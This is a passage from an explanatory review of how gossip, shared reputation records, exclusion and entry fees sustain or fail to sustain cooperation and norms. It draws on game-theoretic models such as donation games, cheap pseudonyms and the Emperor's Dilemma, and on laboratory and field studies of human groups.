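In the first row, defectors would take over. At the threshold, agents still refuse one another almost half the time. Even with enough gossip, universal defection remains stable, so a population has to start with enough discriminating agents to reach the better outcome.

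The two forms of gossip have the same effects but require different amounts of communication. With 100 agents, τ = 0.12 means about 12 rounds in which every agent asks a peer about each of the other 99, or roughly 1,200 questions per agent in each period. Consulting a single source takes about 33 questions. With 1,000 agents, the figures are about 120,000 and 330. The model ignores the burden of communication, which may be reasonable for short messages between programs, but the difference in the number of questions is a strong practical argument for a common source such as a published log or a rating service.

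Agents can also agree on an opinion that is wrong. Agents in the model copy a mistaken opinion as readily as a correct one, so gossip spreads errors and does not, on average, correct them. An agent that consults ten peers after a long period of gossip may hear one witness's opinion repeated ten times. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people give more credence to gossip from several independent sources, but this protects them only if the sources really are independent.

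Kawakatsu and colleagues also modelled errors in passing gossip on, and biased gossip, which misreports reputations in one direction. Bias could help or hinder cooperation, depending on its strength and whether it favoured good or bad reports. So a false report can harm the agent it concerns without reducing cooperation in the group.

Agents can also change how they judge one another. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced good-or-bad ratings with a finer scale, so one misperception need not reverse an agent's reputation. According to Lab Manager, Plotkin's group later proposed that observers look at several of an agent's actions and excuse some bad ones, which the group calls "look twice, forgive once". Neither method needs a shared record, but both require each agent to remember more.

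The theory is much better established when there is a shared record. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies which norms are stable under public assessment, even when agents make mistakes. There is no comparably complete account for private opinions.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

A shared record needs someone to report to it. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the recipient neither gained nor lost by reporting a refusal. But *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that if exclusion is permanent, a victim can do better by hiding the offence and then cheating someone else.

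Their example has three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and nobody else sees what happens between them. When two agents meet, each chooses an effort level a, loses a² and gives its partner a + a². If both choose a, each ends up with a. An agent that shirks while its partner works loses nothing and gains a + a². Higher effort therefore benefits both partners but also makes shirking more tempting.

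Suppose for simplicity that all future meetings with one partner are worth as much as one meeting today, which holds when the rate λ at which a pair meets equals the rate r at which agents discount the future. Without gossip, Ann risks only her relationship with Bob when she shirks on him. Shirking brings her a + a², while working brings a now and a later, so the pair can sustain effort of up to 1. If Carol automatically learned of the offence, shirking would lose Ann both relationships. Working would then be worth 3a, and all three could sustain effort of up to 2.

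If the news depends on Bob, Ann may meet Carol before he does and cheat her too, which makes cheating somewhat more attractive. Effort of 1.25 would still be sustainable if Ann could count on Bob to tell Carol the truth when he next meets her.

But Bob has a reason to hide the offence when he meets Carol, who doesn't yet know about it. If he reports Ann, both shun her for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other, and a pair on its own can sustain effort of no more than 1. Bob gets 1 today and 1 from future meetings, a total of 2. If he hides the offence, Carol puts in 1.25, and Bob can shirk and collect 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81. Carol will shun him afterwards, but he still gets more than the 2 he would have earned by reporting Ann.

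Bob therefore keeps quiet, and Ann has no reason to fear gossip. Concealment stops benefiting him only when the normal level of effort is 1 or less, which the agents could have achieved without talking to each other. Ali and Miller prove more generally that, in their model, when exclusion is permanent and agents choose what to reveal, no agent expects to earn more than it could if each relationship stood alone.

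This result holds without false accusations. Agents in the model can withhold information but not invent it, and letting them invent it would only give them more ways to deviate. The result depends somewhat on timing. Ali and Miller note in an appendix that permanent exclusion can do better than separate relationships if agents meet at fixed intervals, but the advantage disappears as the intervals become very short.

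Permanent exclusion fails because it removes part of the victim's own reason to behave well. If Ann is permanently excluded for cheating Bob, he no longer has to worry about losing her cooperation. If she will eventually return, he still risks losing it by cheating Carol, because he would become an outcast himself and have to wait for readmission before he could work with either of them again. Reporting Ann and working honestly with Carol then becomes his better choice.

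The exclusion has to be long enough to deter Ann but short enough that Bob cares about her return. Ali and Miller model forgiveness as a public signal that arrives at random and restores an offender's good standing. According to their slides on the paper, some temporary rule beats permanent exclusion when r < 2λ(N − 3), where N is the total number of agents. This condition gets easier to meet as the group grows. Four agents who meet and discount at the rates used above satisfy it, but three agents never do, so forgiveness is not guaranteed to help Ann, Bob and Carol. Forgiveness is useful here even when the offender is certainly guilty, because it keeps witnesses honest. It is often justified instead as a way to reform offenders or to limit the harm from mistakes.

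Another solution is to arrange dealings so that the likely witness has no temptation to cheat. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that if only one side of a market is tempted to cheat, the need for truthful reports does not limit the volume of trade. If a buyer pays first and the seller then chooses the quality, only the seller can cheat, and the buyer can report a bad seller without giving up any opportunity. The same would apply to a program that pays in advance for computing time. The added institution is a rule about who moves first, or outside enforcement of one side's obligations.

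### Why an agent would gossip at all

Even an agent with nothing to hide may not bother to report. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024) suggests that gossips receive more cooperation, because agents who might otherwise behave selfishly have reason to treat them well if they will tell others how they were treated. More agents therefore become gossips, and they keep sharing the information that reputations depend on without being paid to do so.

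The argument rests on an agent-based evolutionary model in which agents have strategies for gossiping and for choosing whom to cooperate with. According to *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, agents tend to abandon three strategies over time: cooperating with everyone, cooperating with no one, and cooperating only with agents that don't gossip, which makes an agent a "reverse opportunist". This last strategy is a poor one if the gossips it treats worse are the agents who spread information.

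This fits the finding of Santos and colleagues that costly reporting can survive if donors can predict who will report. It also shows that the mechanism requires others to know whether an agent tends to gossip, so each agent needs a lasting reputation for gossiping.

An agent can have a reason to gossip without having a reason to gossip truthfully. Gilson (2024) writes in *Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?* that gossip deters selfishness if it is accurate. If others believe an agent's lies, appeasing that agent would be as worthwhile as appeasing an honest one. Experiments on false reports suggest how much damage such agents can do, but even without this evidence, the theory implies that a group needs some way to check reports or hold reporters responsible for them.

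### Returning under a new name

Exclusion depends on the group recognising the offender when it comes back. Online, and especially among programs, getting a new name may take almost no effort. An agent can then refuse to help, drop its name and return with a clean record, so the threat of exclusion doesn't deter it.

In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent can refuse to help, saving 1 point, then change its name and still receive 5 from a donor who gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. It can do this every time. Nowak and Sigmund's successful players are open to this trick because they help newcomers.

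Gossip and a shared record don't help against an offender who returns under a new name, because both are tied to the old one. The only defence the group itself has is to trust newcomers less. It can't treat newcomers better than it treats known offenders, because any offender can become a newcomer.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models a large population in which agents meet in random pairs, come and go, sometimes make mistakes, and can freely change their names. Each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the pair does best if both cooperate but each agent gains by defecting. Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established agents until they have earned a reputation. They also proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation. The poor treatment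 of honest newcomers therefore results from letting agents change their names, and a better convention can't remove it.

In the donation game, dues can mean refusing help to any agent that has not yet helped someone under its current name. An offender that changes its name then still loses the next 5 points and has to help someone before anyone helps it again. Honest conduct is worthwhile if γ ≥ c/b, as it is with permanent names. However, an honest newcomer whose first turn is as a recipient goes without help, and the group loses b − c, or 4 points. The missed help is a tenth of what the newcomer would otherwise have received if it stays for 20 rounds, half of them as a recipient, and all of it if it stays for two. Dues therefore deprive honest newcomers of a small share of their help in a settled population, but a large share in one where most agents exist for a single task.

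An entry fee is another way to make a name worth keeping, though someone has to collect it. In the same example, suppose an agent must pay F for a name. Refusing saves 1 point now but means paying F for a new name in the next round, so the fee deters refusal if γF ≥ 1. A fee of 2 is enough for agents with γ of at least 0.5. However, it would keep out a newcomer with γ = 0.4 whose first turn is as a donor, because that agent expects to gain only about 1.2 points from taking part. The same agent would cooperate if names were permanent, since the threshold would be only 0.2. Friedman and Resnick make the same general point, that a fee lets the group trust newcomers but keeps out those who have little to gain.

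They also proposed names that are free but can't be replaced. A trusted issuer gives each participant a single name for a given setting, and uses encryption so that it can't tell which participant holds which name. An agent can then be anonymous but can't escape its record. This removes the need to mistreat newcomers, but it depends on an issuer that can tell one participant from another. The issuer might check passports for people, but it is less clear what it could check for programs, because an operator can run many copies of one program or replace an expelled program with a slightly altered one. The issuer may have to attach names to operators instead, in which case excluding one program for its conduct could also exclude the operator's other programs.

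## The case that gossip and exclusion hold bad norms in place as firmly as good ones

A shared record, honest reporters and permanent names make exclusion more reliable, but they don't improve the rule that exclusion enforces. If a group of programs shunned anyone who lent computing time, that norm would be as hard to change as a norm of shunning anyone who refused to lend it. On this view, theory can explain why a norm lasts once agents enforce it, but it can't predict which norm a group will end up with.

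### Punishing those who fail to punish

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out the argument in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their first model, some agents punish free riders while others contribute without punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that the second-order free-rider problem keeps punishers to a modest share of the population, even if punishing brings them a private gain. A second model added "moralists", which contribute, punish free riders, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. This last rule is Axelrod's metanorm, but Boyd and Richerson noticed that the same threat could enforce any behaviour, including behaviour that doesn't help the group.

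Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, describes a simpler model in which the reason is easy to see. Each contributor pays c and adds b to a public good that a large population shares. Punishers also contribute. They impose a loss of p on non-contributors, and a smaller loss of αp on contributors who don't punish. When nearly everyone is a punisher, agents earn about

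- b − c if they contribute and punish,
- b − p if they don't contribute,
- b − c − αp if they contribute but don't punish.

All three payoffs include b because one agent's contribution makes no noticeable difference in a large population. Punishers therefore do best whenever p > c and α is above zero, whatever the value of b. With c = 1 and p = 2, complying is worth one point more than breaking the rule. Fowler assumes that contributions are useful, but the comparison would be the same if they were wasted (b = 0) or harmed everyone (b = −3). Punishers also lose very little once everyone complies, because there is hardly anyone to punish. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) likewise shows that norms can be stable even when they reduce both individual and group payoffs.

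The weak point is the punishment of non-punishers. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people do this, and Fowler acknowledges that they rarely do in laboratory experiments. He replies that α can be tiny, since any loss puts non-punishers behind. But an agent could then gain by punishing non-punishers a little less than others do, which is the regress Galan and Izquierdo found in metanorms. Fowler stops it by having punishers also penalise anyone who punishes non-punishers too lightly. Agents would then need to know how severely everyone else had responded to each breach.

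### When refusing to deal costs nothing

Exclusion can hold a bad norm in place without this extra monitoring, because an agent that refuses to help keeps the points it would lose by helping. In the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose the group adds a rule that donors must destroy x of their own points each time they give. Recipients report any donor that breaks the rule, and later donors refuse to help it.

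An agent in good standing now gives up c + x points in one round and receives b in the next. Complying is worthwhile if γb ≥ c + x, so x can be as high as 3.5. With x = 3, the group gains 1 point from each donation instead of 4, and an agent's total over the whole game falls from 18.4 points to about 2.6. An agent that broke the rule would get nothing at best. A donor that refuses to help a rule-breaker saves 4 points and keeps its standing, so no one has to punish agents that fail to shun. Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners could sustain wasteful projects for the same reason.

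The argument is weaker when both sides gain from dealing with each other. Suppose two agents each gain 4 points when they trade. Refusing a known cheat protects a trader from a loss, but refusing an honest partner who broke a pointless rule means giving up 4 points. Traders would then shun the rule-breaker only if dealing with it made them outcasts too. With one trade per round and γ = 0.9, an outcast would lose 36 points from future trades, which is a strong threat if others find out. But neither party to a secret trade has a reason to report it, so exclusion somewhat favours good norms in trade.

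Rewards for good conduct can also give agents a reason to enforce bad norms. In the simulations from *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, individual incentives to work for the collective good sometimes led members to enforce norms against such work. For example, a bonus for the best performer gives everyone else a reason to shun whoever works hardest.

### Why gossip does not rule out universal refusal

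In the endless donation game that Zhu and colleagues analyse, universal defection remains an equilibrium even with public gossip, because a lone giver gets nothing back. The giver loses c however large the benefit b is and however patient the agents are (γ). Gossip is also useless if recipients' messages bear no relation to what donors did, because donors then have no reason to act on them.

Their proof that cooperation can last with gossip therefore does not mean that agents will reach it. Suppose a fraction s of donors begin to help any agent that helped in its last turn as a donor. Helping now brings back γsb on average, so it is worthwhile only if s is at least c/(γb), or 22% with the numbers above. In a population of 100, about 22 agents would have to change together, and a smaller group would lose by changing.

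### Enforcing a norm that hardly anyone wants

Agents may even enforce a norm that they privately oppose. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) modelled this in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, named after Andersen's tale of an emperor whose subjects praise clothes that don't exist. They suggest that people who comply to win approval worry that others will see through them, so they press others to comply to look sincere. Gossip can help them do this. In witch hunts, people accused their neighbours to affirm their own standing, and the accused could save themselves only by naming others.

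The model places 1,000 agents on a grid, where each sees only its eight nearest neighbours. A few true believers always comply with the norm. The others oppose it with a conviction S, which varies from just above 0 to 0.38. Social pressure is the fraction of an agent's neighbours that enforce compliance, minus the fraction that enforce deviance. An opponent complies if the pressure exceeds S. If the pressure exceeds S + K, where K = 0.125 is the added burden of enforcing, the opponent also presses others to comply. Believers enforce only when enough of their neighbours deviate. At the start, all agents act on their own beliefs and none enforce.

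Five believers among 995 opponents could set off near-universal enforcement if they were next to each other. An opponent with three of its eight neighbours enforcing is under a pressure of 0.375, which is enough to make it enforce if its conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents. Once these opponents begin enforcing, agents further out also have three enforcing neighbours, and the norm spreads across the grid. Enforcement then continues even if the believers stop, because the opponents keep pressuring one another. Having as many fully committed opponents as believers could not prevent this. In a version where agents sometimes acted at random, cascades could start without any believers.

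The cascade failed when agents had a more accurate view of the population. If all agents saw each other, five believers exerted almost no pressure, and a cascade started only when about a third of the population were believers. Five believers scattered at random also failed to start one, because no opponent had enough enforcing neighbours. Replacing more than about 1% of local ties with random ties between distant agents weakened cascades, and replacing more than 10% prevented them. With more random ties, nearby agents have fewer neighbours in common, so enforcement in one neighbourhood puts less pressure on agents just outside it.

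Gossip that reaches the whole population might prevent such a cascade by showing how few agents support the norm. It would help less after a cascade, because universal enforcement is an equilibrium in the model even when every agent sees every other, and accurate reports would only confirm that everyone enforces the norm.

The norm collapsed when Centola and colleagues let agents come to believe in what they were enforcing. Converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, and their convictions were too weak to motivate enforcement on their own. As converts stopped enforcing the norm, the pressure on their neighbours fell, until two-thirds of the population refused to comply.

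In their model, Centola and colleagues assumed that people want to look sincere, and they knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured their mechanism over alternatives. Software agents would need a similar reason to enforce norms, such as partners that distrust agents who never report anyone.

### Why a pointless rule can be useful

A norm with no direct value can still benefit a group. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, and "important" if it does. For example, Awá men in Brazil use dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, apparently for no practical reason. Others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

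They argue that agents can learn from silly rules whether others would enforce the important ones. In their simulations, each of 100 agents is either a punisher or a non-punisher. When two agents meet, one is the potential victim of a third party and the other is a bystander. The third party obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the third party obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers give up a small amount of their payoff in each meeting to signal that they will punish. Agents can leave for good and receive 0, so if this loss is negligible, staying is worthwhile only when more than half the members are punishers.

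Suppose 60% of agents are punishers, but a shock has left agents so unsure that their estimate of 60% carries the weight of only two observations. One meeting with a non-punisher lowers an agent's estimate to 40%, and the agent may leave a group that is worth staying in. If silly rules are added, and nine meetings in ten concern them, the agent meets ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise have met one. If six of the ten are punishers, its estimate stays at 60%.

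When signalling was only a small burden, about 75% of groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps after such a shock, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of agents were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which benefited their members because staying harmed them.

These results support silly rules only when the rules are easy to enforce and agents are unsure how many others will punish violations. When agents already had a good estimate of the number of punishers, adding silly rules made groups shrink and collapse more often. The model also assumes that agents who enforce silly rules enforce important ones too. Axelrod made a similar assumption in the metanorms game, where one trait governed both kinds of punishment. If agents could earn trust by enforcing easy rules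 while ignoring harder ones, silly rules would mislead observers.

### Competition, departure and renegotiation

Even if enforcement can stabilise any norm within a group, groups with better norms may replace the rest. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews the theory that groups settle on different norms and the more cooperative groups outcompete the others. For this to happen, groups' norms must stay different for long enough to affect their success, and bad norms must cause groups to die out or copy others. Smith accepts that cultural groups compete, but finds it unclear whether conformity and indiscriminate punishment of norm-breakers keep groups at different equilibria. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, note that costly punishment can evolve through group survival if group extinctions are common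 enough. An operator of software agents could select among groups by shutting down those that perform badly, provided it ran several groups and measured the harm their norms did.

Competition between groups may fail to discourage some harmful enforcement. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors more when their group competed with another, but "perverse" punishment of cooperators did not change.

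Groups can also lose members without dying out. SHIPS Education's *The Evolution of Morality*, a teaching resource, cites a 2006 experiment in which people preferred groups that enforced cooperation with sanctions over groups where they were free to be selfish. In Fowler's model, agents can stay out of the public good and receive a fixed payoff. If a useless norm leaves members with −1 and they could get 0 outside, they leave and the norm disappears. Fowler concludes that when participation is optional, punishment can sustain only norms that make members better off than outsiders. Universal defection is also unstable, because agents do better outside a group that produces nothing.

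The option to leave removes norms that leave members worse off than outsiders, but it does not select the best of those that remain. If outsiders get 0 points, a norm that gives each member 0.5 can be as stable as one that gives 5. Punishers in Fowler's model leave non-participants alone, but a group that persuaded outside partners to shun anyone who left would lower the payoff from leaving, and could then sustain a worse norm.

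Moving to another group also has a drawback, because newcomers may have to earn their standing. In the donation game with the rule about destroying points, an agent that must destroy x points each time loses x/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3x, over the rest of the game. If moving means losing one donation of 5 points, leaving is worthwhile only if x is above about 0.95. Agents would leave a group that made them destroy 3 points each time, but they would stay in one that made them destroy half a point.

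Agents might instead agree to change the norm. Smith suggests that people evaluate and reshape norms in their own interest rather than simply accepting them. Everyone would gain from abolishing the rule about destroying points, so a proposal could succeed if each agent trusted the others to switch at the same time. But agents must be able to propose a change without losing standing. In the model of Centola and colleagues, an agent that proposed dropping the norm would reveal the disbelief it was trying to hide. Agreement is also harder when some agents benefit from the norm, for instance because it excludes their competitors. Those agents would have to give up their advantage or accept compensation for it.

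## Do gossip and exclusion raise cooperation in human groups, and at what cost?

Models can show when gossip and exclusion would make cooperation worthwhile, but not whether people report one another, act on the reports, or behave better after being excluded for a time. In laboratory games, people often do all three. They contribute more to a public good when others can report on them, and still more when others can also vote them out. Exclusion lowers earnings at first, mostly for the excluded member. The evidence that gossip alone raises cooperation is less consistent. A detailed record from a foraging society contains much criticism but almost no expulsion.

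### Notes, and then votes

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, combined the two mechanisms in a public goods game with 216 people. Participants played in groups of four, received 10 points a round (worth 25 US cents) and decided how much to put into a pot that then doubled. After each round they saw what the others had contributed and moved to a new group. Each participant played three versions of the game for six rounds each. Participants got a new code letter for each version and never met the same person twice within one.

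In the basic version, participants only made contributions. In the gossip version, each participant leaving a group could also send a note about one of its members to that member's next partners. In the third version, the new partners could read the notes and then vote anonymously to exclude someone from the round, which took two votes.

| Version | Average contribution in round 1 (out of 10) | Average total over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
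|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rising |

The totals count an excluded member's contribution as zero, so those who played in the third version gave a little over 8 points a round. Nobody had received any notes or votes when round 1 was played, so participants must have given more in that round because they knew that others might report on them or exclude them.

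Gossip therefore added about 12 points to the total, and the vote added another 13. No version had a vote without notes, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of exclusion alone. That effect would probably be small in this design, because participants would be voting on strangers they knew nothing about.

Contributions may have fallen in the gossip version because bad news about a partner made participants fear being exploited. In the donation game, a donor can refuse one known defector and still help everyone else. But in a public goods game without exclusion, participants can withhold benefits from a free rider only by contributing less, which hurts the other two members just as much.

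Participants used more than 80% of their chances to send a note, and wrote mostly about people who had given less than their group's average. Feinberg and colleagues had coders score each note as favourable (+1), neutral (0) or unfavourable (−1), and added up the scores for each person. Each additional point lowered the odds of exclusion by at least 70%. Nobody excluded their group's highest contributor.

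People who had just sat out a round gave 2.86 points more on their return than they had before it, while the others raised their contributions by only 0.26 points over the same period. Some of that difference may be chance, since people picked out for an unusually low contribution tend to give more next time anyway. Participants who sat out round 2 still gave clearly less than the rest in round 3. In later rounds the gap was no longer statistically significant, though it came close twice. Most of them seem to have conformed rather than retaliated, but they may not have become as generous as everyone else.

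How much a group loses by excluding someone depends on what that person would have contributed. When three members contribute all 10 of their points and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 15 points each and the free rider with 25. If they exclude the free rider, the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 instead of 2, so the three members' 30 points become 45 and each again gets 15. The three lose nothing, and the free rider loses 25 points. Their position is close to that of Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners, who keep what they would have spent on helping. If the excluded person would have contributed 4 points, each of the others loses 2.

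Earnings in the third version were low at first, when groups were excluding people and the pots were smaller. Average earnings per person were the highest of the three versions by round 5, and total group earnings were the highest by round 6. A game of three or four rounds would have made exclusion look unprofitable.

### Expulsion on a public record

Groups don't need gossip if everyone can see everyone's record. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested exclusion under that condition with 128 students at Brown University, who played in groups of 16 for 15 periods. The screen listed each member's recent contributions and overall average. Each period, every member received 10 experimental dollars to keep or put in a shared pot, and every dollar in the pot paid 20 cents to each member. Each would therefore earn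 32 dollars a period if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed.

Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the endowment in the first period to 8% in the last. In the games with expulsion, half of the members could vote someone out for the remaining periods. Anyone voted out joined a second group, which had no votes and an endowment of only 5 dollars. Contributions in the main group started between 83% and 95% of the endowment and then rose. In one set of games, every remaining member contributed their full endowment from period 10 to period 13.

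Groups achieved this with few expulsions. They expelled an average of 4.5 members in games that followed a game without expulsion, 2.25 when expulsion was available from the start, and 1.25 when the same people played with it a second time. Every expelled member was the lowest or second-lowest contributor. Members could see how many votes each person had received, and many low contributors raised their contributions before the votes against them reached half. Each vote against a member was associated with that member contributing about 0.4 dollars more in the next period.

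Participants who voted for an expulsion paid a fee of 25 experimental cents. Most of the people they expelled were still contributing, on average just over 6 dollars, and if those contributions had continued, every remaining member would have received another 1.20 dollars a period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that players who cared only about their own earnings, and knew that all the others did too, would never vote to expel anyone. Participants did so anyway, presumably because free riding annoyed them. A program built to maximise its own score might not vote to expel anyone, in which case the threat of expulsion would not deter free riding.

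Average earnings, counting the expelled members, were higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without. The expelled members did badly. Each dollar contributed returned 20 cents to each member, so contributing benefited a group only if it had more than five members, and the group they were sent to never got that large. Most of them soon stopped contributing.

Contributions dropped sharply in the last period, which no vote followed. Declines were much milder in other experiments that let members communicate or grouped high contributors together, so Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another. A follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed expulsion only once, after round 5 of 15. When a vote on punishment was also scheduled after round 10, participants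 contributed more in the rounds before it. Both results suggest that people respond mainly to a threat that still lies ahead.

Losing a member matters more in a small group. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) reports a harsher test with 96 students in Bonn. They played in 16 fixed groups of six, for ten periods with exclusion and ten without. Each token in the pot paid 0.6 tokens to every member. Three votes removed someone from a full group until the end of the ten periods. The excluded person still received 10 tokens a period but got nothing from the pot, and each remaining member lost up to 6 tokens a period.

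The groups excluded 33 of the 96 participants, nearly half of them in the first two periods. The remaining members contributed more than 80% of their tokens after the early periods. The average was around 70% even with excluded participants counted as contributing nothing, while contributions in the ordinary game declined steeply. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe the effect on net earnings as positive and significant, and Giardini and Vilone (2016) repeat the claim in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*. But in the original study's more cautious test, which compared whole-game averages for each group, the net gain was significant only at the 7% level. Exclusion probably raises net earnings in groups this small, but by an uncertain amount.

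### Are fines worse?

Neither of these expulsion experiments included fines. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues compare their result with other researchers' earlier experiments, in which members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Those fines raised contributions almost to the maximum, but earnings did not rise significantly once the cost of punishing was deducted. The comparison favours exclusion, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

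*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) directly compared gossip with fines. It recruited 265 Americans online for a four-round public goods game with the same group size, endowment and doubling of contributions as Feinberg and colleagues' game. Some participants could send notes about group members to those members' next partners. Some could fine each other, spending 1 point to deduct 3. Others could do both or neither, and no one could exclude a group member.

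Participants who could gossip contributed an average of 7.4 points a round, against 6.4 for those who could not. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Fines made less difference, with averages of 7.2 points with them and 6.6 without. That gap could easily be due to chance, though fines seemed to be starting to work in the last two rounds.

The effects on earnings were clearer. Wu and colleagues report that gossip raised earnings and fines lowered them, but in their averages each effect depended on whether the other option was available. Over four rounds, participants earned about 63 points with neither option, 49 with fines alone, 67 with gossip alone and 62 with both (calculated from the averages and differences in the paper). Gossip added about 13 points when people could also fine each other, but only 3 or 4 when they could not, which is too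 little to distinguish from chance. The likely reason is that people who could gossip used fines less, so gossip helped earnings in this experiment mainly by replacing a more wasteful form of punishment.

Four rounds may be too few to judge fines fairly. Punishing is expensive at the start, when there is most to punish, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that it becomes more efficient over a longer game. They also let participants gossip for free. Another weakness is that the experimenters had to play some of the roles themselves, using the same fixed strategy in every condition, because participants dropped out or failed to log in.

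After the public goods game, each participant played a trust game with new partners and no gossip. An investor could send up to 10 points, which were tripled, and the receiver chose how much to return. People who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points instead of 6.4 and returned 40% instead of 32%. Fines had no such lasting effect. The effect of gossip continued after gossip ended, whereas cooperation collapsed after the last expulsion vote. However, the trust game lasted only two rounds, with each person playing each role once.

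*Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of the finding in a later experiment. Of 240 students in the Netherlands, 80 divided 100 units between themselves and a partner. They gave away 53 on average when they knew the partner's opinion of them would reach the next person they dealt with, and 43 otherwise. But gossip did not make people more trusting or more trustworthy overall in the trust game that followed. When the partner could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, gossip was associated with less trust and smaller returns. Perhaps the next person gave the divider little credit for generosity that might have come from fear of rejection. Each condition had only 20 people in each role, and the researchers did not assign the conditions at random, so this pattern needs confirmation.

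### An experiment in which gossip barely worked

Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, got much weaker results in a harder game. They had 160 participants in Budapest play a prisoner's dilemma in sessions of 20, with two partners drawn at random each round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1,500 forints (about €4.70) and mutual defection 500. A player who defected on a cooperator got 2,500 and the cooperator got nothing. Participants could not choose or exclude partners.

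Participants only played the game for the first five rounds. From round 6 on, each also saw the result of one game between two other players and could send one recipient up to four smiling, neutral or sad faces about other players. Each also kept a private rating of everyone from 0 to 100. Some sessions limited the total rating points each participant could give, so raising one player's rating meant lowering another's. In some sessions, participants also earned money for having a good average rating.

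Cooperation rose from 21% in the first five rounds to 33% in round 6 where ratings were both limited and paid. It rose slightly but not significantly in two other conditions, and did not rise where ratings were unlimited and unpaid. Over the remaining rounds, cooperation fell to its starting level or lower in every condition.

Participants made their round 6 choices before any messages had arrived, so the rise was a response to the prospect of gossip, as in the first round of Feinberg and colleagues' game. It faded once messages were circulating. However, cooperation usually declines in games like this, and because every session introduced gossip at the same point, the experiment can't show how far cooperation would have fallen without it. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of gossip could not sustain cooperation, but it does not show that gossip had no effect.

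The messages mostly matched what the senders had seen, so dishonesty doesn't seem to explain the failure. Participants cooperated more with people they rated highly, but they had to keep track of 19 others by number and sent only about half the messages they could have. They also couldn't avoid a bad partner. They could only defect, which others could then hold against them.

Samu and colleagues found that participants judged a player mainly by whether that player had cooperated and by their own earlier rating of the player. The partner's reputation made little difference, so defecting on a known defector hurt a player's rating about as much as defecting on a cooperator. This is close to image scoring, which also penalises refusing to help a bad partner, whereas the leading eight rules excuse it. Feinberg and colleagues' participants could vote to exclude someone without damaging their own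 record, because the vote was anonymous and separate from the decision to contribute.

### Talk and expulsion among the Ju/'hoansi

In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), the anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded how people enforce norms when no experimenter limits their options. She analysed 308 conversations from 1974 and 1996–1997 in camps and villages of 20 to 40 people in Botswana and Namibia. The Ju/'hoansi were mainly foragers in 1974, shared food widely and had no formal leaders with the power to command.

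People criticized someone's conduct in 171 conversations (56%) and praised it in only 22. Mockery, joking and pantomime made up 22% of the criticism, plain complaint 41%, harsh criticism 35%, and criticism with violence the remaining 2%. People responded to one man who acted like a "big shot" with jokes at first and, over the following days, with harsh criticism. He slaughtered one of his few cows and shared out the meat.

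Little of this criticism was gossip in the sense of telling people about an act they had not seen. In 69% of cases the offender was present or within earshot, and in another 21% close relatives were there to pass on the message. News of criticism seldom travelled far beyond the camp. In groups of this size most people already knew what had happened, and they talked to warn the offender and find out who agreed.

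The table gives the outcomes of the 171 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 66 | 39% |
| Group opinion turned against the offender | 44 | 26% |
| Someone took or considered corrective action | 22 | 13% |
| Others told the critic to stop | 12 | 7% |
| The target answered back | 8 | 5% |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 7 | 4% |
| Others refused to share or interact | 5 | 3% |
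| Violence | 5 | 3% |
| Ostracism | 2 | 1% |

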